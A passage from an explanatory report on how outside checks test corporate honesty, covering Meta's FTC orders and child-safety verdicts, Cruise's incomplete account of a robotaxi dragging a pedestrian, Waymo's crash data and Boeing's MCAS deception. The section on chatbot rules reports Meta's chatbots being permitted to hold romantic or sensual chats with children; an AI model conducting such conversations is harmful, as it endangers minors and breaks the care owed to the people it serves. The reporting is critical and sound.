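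The outside assessments had not caught the problem. The accounting firm PwC examined Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017, a period that began before Facebook learned of the transfer, and concluded that its controls were working effectively. A clean result offers little reassurance if the auditor would miss an incident like this one.

The Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, surveyed Facebook users about one of the company's assurances before and after the scandal. In 2017, 79% agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information. In the week after the news broke, 27% agreed, and after Zuckerberg apologised and testified to Congress, 28% did. The question measured belief in the company's commitment, not in a particular factual claim, and the surveys had no rival company for comparison. Still, the fall followed a specific event, so general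 suspicion of corporate motives can't easily explain it.

### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charge that it had broken the 2012 order. The penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed. Joe Simons, the FTC's chairman, said that despite "repeated promises to its billions of users", the company had undermined their choices. He said the new terms were meant to change its "entire privacy culture".

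The new order relied less on the company's word. It required an independent privacy committee on the board, with the power to approve and remove the officers who run the privacy programme. Zuckerberg and those officers had to separately certify compliance with the privacy programme every quarter and with the whole order every year. A false certificate exposes the signer to personal civil and criminal penalties. A certificate is therefore more credible than a press statement, but only if a false one is likely to be discovered.

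Outside assessments continued every two years, but under stricter rules. The assessor had to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and could not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers said. Facebook was barred from misleading the assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, and to report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

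Facebook's general counsel said the agreement would require "a fundamental shift in the way we approach our work". Two of the five commissioners voted against it. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left in place the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to break its promises. The think tank New America considered even the record fine too small, and Eric Null gave its view in *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (2019).

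### The 2023 allegations

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also failed to comply with the new order. Samuel Levine, who led its consumer protection bureau, said, "Facebook has repeatedly violated its privacy promises". The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which the FTC considered serious enough to put the public at risk. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a person had not used for 90 days, but the FTC alleged that some developers kept their access until mid-2020. It also alleged that Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, had let some of them join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved, despite Meta's promise to parents that this could not happen. The alleged failures resulted from coding errors, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*,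 so they may be stronger evidence about Meta's competence than about its honesty.

The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme had no material gaps, so Meta's own assurance would no longer be enough.

Meta called the action "a political stunt", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its lawyer later told the commissioners that the company "vigorously" disputed the factual allegations, according to a transcript published by the FTC (2024). The American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the FTC, objected that the case relied on a 2021 assessment, the first in a series due every two years. This objection has some force, because a first assessment of a large new programme will probably find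 gaps. It is more useful to ask whether Meta closed them.

That question is unsettled because Meta and the FTC are still arguing over who can change the order. In March 2024, two courts refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta challenged it on constitutional grounds. One of the judges, Randolph Moss, reasoned that if the FTC was right about the risk to consumers, going ahead was in the public interest (Fortune, 2024). Meta's constitutional challenge has been on hold since June 2025, according to the docket in Law360's *META PLATFORMS, INC. v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*.

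In a second case, Meta argues that only the federal court that approved the 2020 settlement can revise it. The judge, Timothy Kelly, first held that he had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025. Meta then renewed its request. The government opposed it in April 2026, arguing that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that already let the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). The two sides were still disputing the court's authority at a hearing in November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Depending on the outcome, Meta could lose the right to train AI on minors' data, according to Yuan and Swift's *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

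### Haugen's disclosures

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research found social apps could benefit mental health. In August two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked Facebook for its internal findings on young people, but it did not hand over the studies. That year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One slide from 2019 summarised research on Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." After the Journal published the studies, the senators said Facebook was "incapable of holding itself accountable".

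Facebook replied that the press had misread the research, because the one-in-three figure described only girls who already had body image problems. For 11 of the 12 problems in the study, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The research also relied on teenagers' own accounts, which cannot show that Instagram caused anything. Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would set up a large programme to produce it.

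These are fair points about the science, but they don't explain why Facebook withheld the studies from the senators. Zuckerberg's question also raises a problem for regulators, because if a company's own research is the best evidence against it, a cautious company may stop doing it, and outsiders would then know even less. Courts have since had to decide how much of its research Meta must disclose. In July 2026 the highest court in Washington, D.C., left in place orders that Meta hand over certain communications about internal research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

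Haugen's documents also showed how a true statistic can mislead. Facebook had publicly reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 97% before any user complained. Internal estimates suggested that it acted on only 3% to 5% of all hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 39 before anyone reported them. The published rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, while 96% of the hateful posts stay up. Facebook answered that the best measure was how often people saw hate speech, which it put at about five in every 10,000 views and falling. That is a reasonable measure, but outsiders had to rely on Facebook for the number.

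### Chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, based on an internal document of more than 200 pages. The document set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The chatbots could engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

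Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta was in effect attributing the rules to a failure of competence, but an isolated mistake was less plausible given how many departments had approved the document.

Officials reacted with Meta's earlier conduct in mind. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, wrote that Meta had withdrawn the passages "only after" it "got CAUGHT". Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies that social media had harmed children partly because governments had acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." They were judging chatbots by the record of social media, and the wider AI industry by the record of social media companies. This was reasonable for Meta, which makes both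 products and had again learned from a reporter that a problem was important. The record of social media is a weaker reason to doubt an AI developer that never ran a social network.

Meta then said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October 2025 it announced parental controls. Outsiders can test some of these promises by opening an account as a teenager and talking to the bots, but they can't easily tell how often the safeguards fail across millions of private conversations.

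### Child-safety cases in 2026

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were and had put young people at risk of sexual exploitation and mental harm. The jury set the penalty at $375 million, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million.

A larger case, brought by 29 states, went to trial in federal court in California that month. The states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to young people and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Before the trial, the court refused to dismiss the claims. According to its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the children's privacy law, which was "consistent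 with its position". A company can take that position by maintaining that the requirements don't apply to its service, so the order did not by itself establish a violation.

About a week into the trial, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), though some outlets put the total at $18 billion. Cobb (2026), in *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion*, reported that the payments would run for ten years and that Meta denied wrongdoing. The states will receive the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). The judge approved the deal with the 29 states on the day Meta announced it.

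Meta also accepted limits on its products, listed in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026). Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They can't see "likes" on their posts or use cosmetic surgery filters, and they can choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will oversee compliance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said these reforms mattered far more than the money.

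Any parent with a teenager's phone can check the night-time block. It is much harder to check whether Meta correctly identifies teenagers who claim to be adults, and the block doesn't apply to the ones Meta misses. To check that identification, the states will depend on the auditor having good access to Meta's data.

Other officials soon used the settlement to press for more. Florida, which had not joined it, asked a state court in October to order age checks and limits on addictive features, arguing that the settlement proved Meta could provide them, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. Although the settlement had given the states detailed promises and an auditor, a coalition of nearly every state attorney general urged Congress in November to pass further protections for minors, as reported in Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal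 Didn't Go Far Enough*.

### The New Mexico privacy verdict

In September 2026 a second New Mexico jury considered Facebook's privacy promises, including its response to Cambridge Analytica. In 2018 the company had promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everyone affected. The jury found that Meta had wilfully misled the public about this investigation, misinformation, hate speech, users' control of their data and the equal enforcement of its rules. According to Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, more than 18.1 million of the about 43.9 million violations (roughly 41%) concerned the investigation, which Facebook had promised in order to repair trust after the scandal.

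The judge, Francis Mathew, identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. The total number of violations is in the millions, presumably because each statement could mislead a large part of the state's population. In October he ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge found Facebook had kept making its promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Facebook had told users about only two apps out of thousands. The judge called the claim that users controlled their data "false", according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026).

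Meta says it will win on appeal, and its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Its lawyers argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements. They also said that the evidence was outdated and that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*).

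The jurors sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, but they found that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. This is slight evidence that people who know of a company's deception can still judge its statements one by one, at least with the help of two weeks of testimony from both sides, which newspaper readers don't have.

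Meta's lawyers also said that the company had changed its policies since the state sued in 2021 and now catches and removes an estimated 99% of content that breaks its rules. The state has asked for an independent monitor, but Judge Mathew has yet to decide whether Meta needs one. He will have to weigh Meta's account of its reforms against his own finding that it misled the public about earlier ones. A monitor could establish whether the 99% figure is a share of all violating content or only of what Meta detects.

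### Whether outside checks restored belief

The FTC's orders made it easier to punish false statements but did little to show the public which statements were true. By the FTC's account, Facebook broke the 2012 order within months, and the penalty came seven years later. The 2023 allegations have gone more than three years without a ruling. Such late penalties deter less, and meanwhile users have no finding by which to judge the company's latest assurance.

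The assessors' record is more encouraging. The early assessments missed a serious failure, but the assessor under the stricter order reported gaps that the FTC then used against Meta. A later clean report would therefore carry more weight. However, the assessor reports to Meta's board and the FTC, so its work can inform the FTC without reassuring the public.

In a Washington Post poll published in December 2021, 72% of American internet users said they trusted Facebook little or not at all to handle their personal data responsibly. Fewer than half said the same of Google, which also earns most of its money from targeted advertising. This gap suggests that Facebook's record mattered, although Google's services differ in other ways. The $5 billion order had been in force for more than a year when the poll was published and had not restored trust, though trust might have been lower without it.

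Distrust has hurt Meta's business less than these figures might suggest. The company earned more than $200 billion in 2025, and its shares rose 2% after the $25 billion judgment. People who distrust a service may still use it because their friends do, so continued use is poor evidence that they believe the company. Critics still cite the record when Meta asks for more trust. After the judgment, Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, objected that Meta was encouraging people to trust Muse with their bank accounts and medical information.

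Meta tried to create an independent check on itself with the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that began hearing appeals over Facebook's and Instagram's content decisions in 2020. Meta funds the board through a trust it endowed with $130 million, so that the company can't cut the budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations.

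The board has been willing to criticise the company. When Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board in 2021, it did not mention "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. When the board asked about the programme, Facebook said that it affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then used Haugen's documents to reveal that cross-check covered millions of users. The board said publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", and Facebook admitted that its answer had been misleading.

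That public rebuke is evidence of the board's independence. But the board learned the truth from a leak, because it had no power to search Facebook's records. Its approval can make a decision about a particular post more credible, since the board can read the post. It adds much less credibility to Meta's claims about privacy, children's ages or private chatbot conversations, because only Meta holds the evidence.

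## Cruise: an incomplete account of a robotaxi crash

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), lost its permits to run driverless cars in California 22 days after a single crash, whereas Meta kept running its services through a decade of orders and verdicts. Cruise had given regulators and journalists an account of the crash that left out the worst part. Three agencies oversaw the company. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated paid rides, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated vehicle safety nationally.

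### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. A driverless Cruise car was approaching in that lane at about 19 mph. It braked, ran over her and stopped briefly. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and filed the firm's analysis with the CPUC as an appendix to a report (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side collision.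 The car therefore tried to pull over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop if the software had classified the collision correctly. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept the software from detecting this.

### What Cruise told each audience

The rest of the filing is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired the day after it lost its permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

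Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, so executives spent the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was wrong. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had then moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed.

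Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and left the public statement unchanged. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that they feared losing credibility if they edited it. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Senior communications staff knew by then that the line was false, so repeating it was the closest Cruise came to a plain lie in this case. Their vice-president argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That might justify silence, but not a false statement. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to answer.

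With officials, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Audience | First briefing on 3 October | What Cruise said about the dragging | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | From the early hours | That the car stopped at once | Never |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Nothing | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV | 11:30 a.m. | Nothing explicit | 13 October |
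| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m. | Confirmed it when an official asked | During the meeting |

The video kept freezing at the NHTSA meeting, and two participants recalled that the engineer showing it stopped at the impact and never resumed. Cruise's team had expected to discuss how the car dragged the pedestrian, which the deputy general counsel called the "biggest issue candidly" in preparation notes. When no regulator raised it, the team marked the question "[Not discussed]". Either the engineer or a regulator remarked that the last thing anyone would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

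Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the department saw. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the whole video, despite a poor connection, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer did not settle the question. At the afternoon meeting with city officials, the video played smoothly, and a fire official quickly asked whether the car had moved again. A Cruise employee who was also seeing it for the first time described the movement as a "jolt of lightning". If the DMV's officials had seen the same footage clearly, at least one of them would probably have asked about the movement too.

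The CPUC learned even less. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) alleged that a Cruise employee had described the car as stopping immediately on impact. The employee says that he offered to show the video and that the commission's analyst declined. The analyst swore that he made no such offer, though an internal Cruise comment written before the dispute supports his account. Cruise's written reply on 19 October described the attempt to pull over but again did not mention the woman underneath the car.

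### Whether the crash or the omission cost Cruise its permits

The California DMV suspended two Cruise permits on 24 October and gave two grounds for each. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the commercial permit, the DMV said that the cars were not safe, since one had moved with a person beneath it, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the movement. In a companion *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the driverless testing permit, the DMV relied on the same two facts and argued that the omission had itself put the public at risk by hindering its assessment of the cars.

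The timing suggests that the omission mattered a good deal. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but waited another 11 days to act. On 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a highway patrol official told a Cruise executive that his colleagues felt "punked". A week later, a consultant passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video. But the DMV may have needed the time to study the crash. NHTSA had also just opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, so safety concerns about Cruise were growing too.

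However, the suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*. Because a safety driver can override the software, this restriction fits a worry about the software better than a general refusal to deal with the company.

The crash alone could have justified a suspension. Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. Cruise probably lost the chance of a milder outcome by giving the DMV an incomplete account of the crash. On the morning of the suspension, its executives begged the DMV for a day of talks and a cooperative solution. A regulator can accept a voluntary pause and a promised repair if it believes what the company says about them. The DMV instead required Cruise to explain the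 crash, prove that its changes worked, and account for its failure to share complete data.

Fixing the software proved easier than getting permission to drive again. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and reported that it had an update that would have kept the car still, but it had not regained its driverless permits when GM gave up on the business 13 months later.

### Poor judgement or intent

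Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The main argument for this view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials the same day. Hiding the video from the DMV would have made little sense when other agencies already had it and could pass it on. According to Bloomberg News, the DMV did learn of the dragging from NHTSA.

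That argument is good evidence against a planned cover-up, but weaker evidence that everyone wanted the DMV to know. Several employees had heard that colleagues were relieved when the department failed to notice the dragging, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel accepted that two senior employees may have felt relief, but reasoned that this did not prove an earlier plan to deceive. However, a person can decide during a meeting to stay silent without having planned it.

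The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) objected that the commissioned reports were inaccurate and incomplete. It also rejected Cruise's meeting with city officials as proof of good faith and asked the CPUC to build its own record. The CPUC declined to investigate independently and relied on the law firm's report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

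Federal investigators did their own investigation, and the result was harsher. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The false record was the written report due within a day of the crash. NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended with the collision.

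The admission does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel, whose finding about intent centred on the briefings. The firm reported that a paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the written report. But company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel, who had called the dragging the biggest issue that same morning. The wording also changed before filing, from the Nissan "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her. Ten days after the crash, the paralegal stated in a second report that there were no updates, and no lawyer reviewed that report. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

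The false written report is therefore established misconduct, while deliberate deception in the briefings remains an allegation. Cruise made its admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, so even that is limited evidence of what any individual intended. Cruise's preferred explanation is bad judgement, which the trust experiments suggest people forgive more easily than an integrity failure.

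Regulators did not need to decide whether Cruise intended to mislead them. Under the CPUC's rules, a company can break its duty not to mislead by omitting essential facts, whatever its intent. This rule is practical because if a company discloses only what officials ask about, its silence about a fault is no evidence that the fault doesn't exist, and officials would have to guess every possible failure and ask about each one.

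The software engineer Dan Luu offers another explanation. He argues that the conduct the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was perhaps more open than most. If so, Cruise's staff may have followed their industry's habits in a field where regulators expect companies to volunteer bad news. That would make individual malice less likely, but it would give outsiders reason to be warier of other technology companies entering such fields.

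### Penalties and GM's withdrawal

Cruise did most of what trust researchers recommend. It published the law firm's report, accepted all the findings and said it was "profoundly remorseful". Its chief executive left, along with key legal, safety and government affairs staff. GM replaced nearly all the management and cut almost a quarter of the nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, a compliance programme and annual reports. In doing so, they gave Cruise credit for the departures, the published investigation and its cooperation.

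The other settlements also required regular reporting instead of relying on the company's word. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four. Those crashes were minor, but the additions show that the October report was not the only incomplete one. The CPUC fined the company $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000.

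The three fines total about $2.1 million, less than the $8 million that SFist reported Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry paying passengers in its home city. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere else.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's technology into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. These were real problems. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, and Cruise had lost about $2.7 billion in 2023 alone. GM had invested another $850 million in June 2024, eight months after the crash, so the scandal did not by itself end its support. But the scandal made the commercial problems worse, because Cruise ran no driverless service for a year while its main rival, Waymo, grew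 to more than 150,000 paid rides a week. If Cruise had kept its permits, the same losses might still have led GM to stop funding it, but probably later.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash records for other researchers to download. Federal rules require Waymo to report these crashes, so outsiders can compare its list with NHTSA's. They can also divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with an estimate for human drivers. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported that in 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads.

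Critics can dispute or recalculate the human estimate, which nobody can do with a bare statement that a car is safe. But the study cannot show whether Waymo's cars are less likely to kill, because it covers too few miles. Americans suffer about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. Waymo also supplies the mileage and writes its own crash reports. Cruise filed its false report in the same federal system. A researcher using that report would have counted the crash correctly but learned nothing about the dragging.

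Waymo has faced scrutiny despite its good statistics. NHTSA investigated its cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles, and closed the case in July 2025 after Waymo had recalled more than 1,200 vehicles to update their software. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars kept passing its buses illegally after the company updated the software to prevent this. The district's bus cameras could show whether that update had worked, which a low overall crash rate could not. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry in January 2026.

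Later that month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation without ordering the cars off the road. This milder treatment is only weak evidence that candour helps a developer, because the child's injuries were far less serious than those of the woman Cruise's car dragged, and NHTSA does not control California's permits. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Investigators can check the car's speed against its records, but the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of human drivers, so they would have to examine the model's assumptions before relying on it.

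## Boeing: how a regulator withdrew and partly returned its reliance

Cruise's owner gave up on robotaxis before California had to decide whether to trust the company's driverless cars again. Boeing also deceived a safety regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it kept building airliners, so the FAA had to keep dealing with it. Over seven years, the FAA took certain safety tasks away from Boeing and then gave them back in steps.

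### Delegated certification

The FAA lets approved manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf, which is called delegation. At Boeing, a unit that the FAA (2026) describes as an independent group representing the agency within the company does this work. Its tasks include issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft is safe to operate. The magazine Airways points out that this is separate from approving the design of a whole model.

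Before delivering a 737 MAX to a US customer, Boeing must certify that the aircraft "has been inspected and is airworthy". The employee who signs the certificate has not watched the work, so they rely on records in which mechanics and inspectors stamp each step as complete. According to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing, the certificate is only as reliable as those stamps.

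### What Boeing admitted

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if the company kept certain promises for three years. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing accepted a detailed account of how two of its pilots had misled the FAA, so the misconduct is established.

When a manufacturer updates an airliner, one FAA group decides whether the new version is airworthy and another decides how much extra training pilots need. Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training for the 737 MAX, which a pilot could finish in hours on a tablet. A stricter level would have required pilots to train in full-flight simulators and made the plane less attractive to airlines.

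The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in one kind of sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in such turns, which passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing later extended the software's speed range, originally Mach 0.6–0.8, down to Mach 0.2, a speed typical of takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

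That November, the MAX's chief technical pilot saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Up to that point they had made an honest mistake. But within nine weeks the chief pilot twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, giving the same reason as before, that it operated outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, and pilots' manuals at US airlines did not mention MCAS either.

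A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The second Boeing pilot then told the FAA that he had not previously known about the wider range. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people, and the United States grounded the MAX three days later.

Responsibility for the deaths is less settled than the deception. Prosecutors said they had no evidence to argue that the deception played a role in the crashes, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*. But a federal judge ruled in 2022 that the conspiracy had directly harmed victims' relatives. A jury acquitted a technical pilot who mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for failures across the company.

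Boeing's fine was $243.6 million, the amount it had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain can't deter a company that has any chance of escaping it. Even a fine of twice the gain, the top of the sentencing range, leaves deception profitable on average if the chance of detection is below one half. Boeing also paid $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families.

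The Justice Department did not require an outside monitor, reasoning that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not aided it, and that other employees had told the airworthiness group about MCAS. Boeing would instead test its own anti-fraud programme and report the results. These terms were generous to a company that had a criminal conviction from 1989 and two later settlements over other misconduct, and that had frustrated the first six months of the MCAS investigation.

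### The door panel and the broken agreement

In January 2024, as the three years were ending, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight over Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and the FAA and the Justice Department stepped up scrutiny of Boeing, as Fortune (2024) reported. The FAA also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to CAPA's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025).

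In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement because its anti-fraud programme did not properly cover its factories. Boeing had disclosed in April that workers at its 787 plant in South Carolina had stamped steps as complete when they were not, and it had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. Employees elsewhere had removed parts without creating the required record, so Boeing could not verify that the parts had been put back correctly. Prosecutors also found that senior executives had prioritised moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, though the company's own assessments had identified such work as a safety risk.

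These are the prosecutors' findings, and Boeing agreed only that they represented the government's view. They describe a different kind of failure from the MCAS deception, because the workers in South Carolina did not understand the stamping rules and Boeing had not trained them effectively. But the employee who signs for an aircraft can't tell a careless false stamp from a dishonest one, so either makes the certificate less reliable.

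### Who chooses the monitor

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept three years of probation under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In the order, quoted in Kowatek's *Judge rejects Boeing plea deal*, he objected that the monitor would answer to the government and not the court, that Boeing could block one of six candidates, and that probation would not oblige Boeing to follow the monitor's advice. HeraldNet's *Federal judge rejects Boeing’s guilty plea related to 737 Max crashes* reported that he wrote that the attempt to ensure compliance "has failed" after three years of government oversight. FreightWaves' *Boeing’s $243M plea deal rejected by federal judge* reported that victims' families wanted the court to select the monitor and receive the reports.

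Judge O'Connor also objected that the parties would have to follow the Justice Department's diversity policy when choosing the monitor. He wanted the monitor chosen "based solely on competency", according to OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024). Government lawyers said they would choose on merit. This dispute had little to do with whether the monitor would be independent of Boeing.

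The rejection left Boeing with more control over its overseer. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute and replaced the monitor with a "compliance consultant".

| | 2021 agreement | Rejected plea deal, 2024 | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Boeing itself | Independent monitor | Boeing, with a consultant |
| Who chooses the checker | Nobody | Government, but Boeing could block one candidate | Boeing proposes, prosecutors approve |
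| Must Boeing follow the advice? | Not applicable | No | No, but it must explain a refusal |
| Who receives the reports | Prosecutors | Government | Prosecutors |

The consultant has some independence, because he or she can't work for Boeing for two years afterwards and must tell prosecutors about any suspected crime. But the consultant does not review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions, and the reports must stay confidential unless the parties agree to release them or prosecutors see a need to.

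Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for victims' families, and at least $455 million for compliance, quality and safety programmes. Boeing could count money it had spent on those programmes since July 2024 towards the $455 million.

### The families' objections

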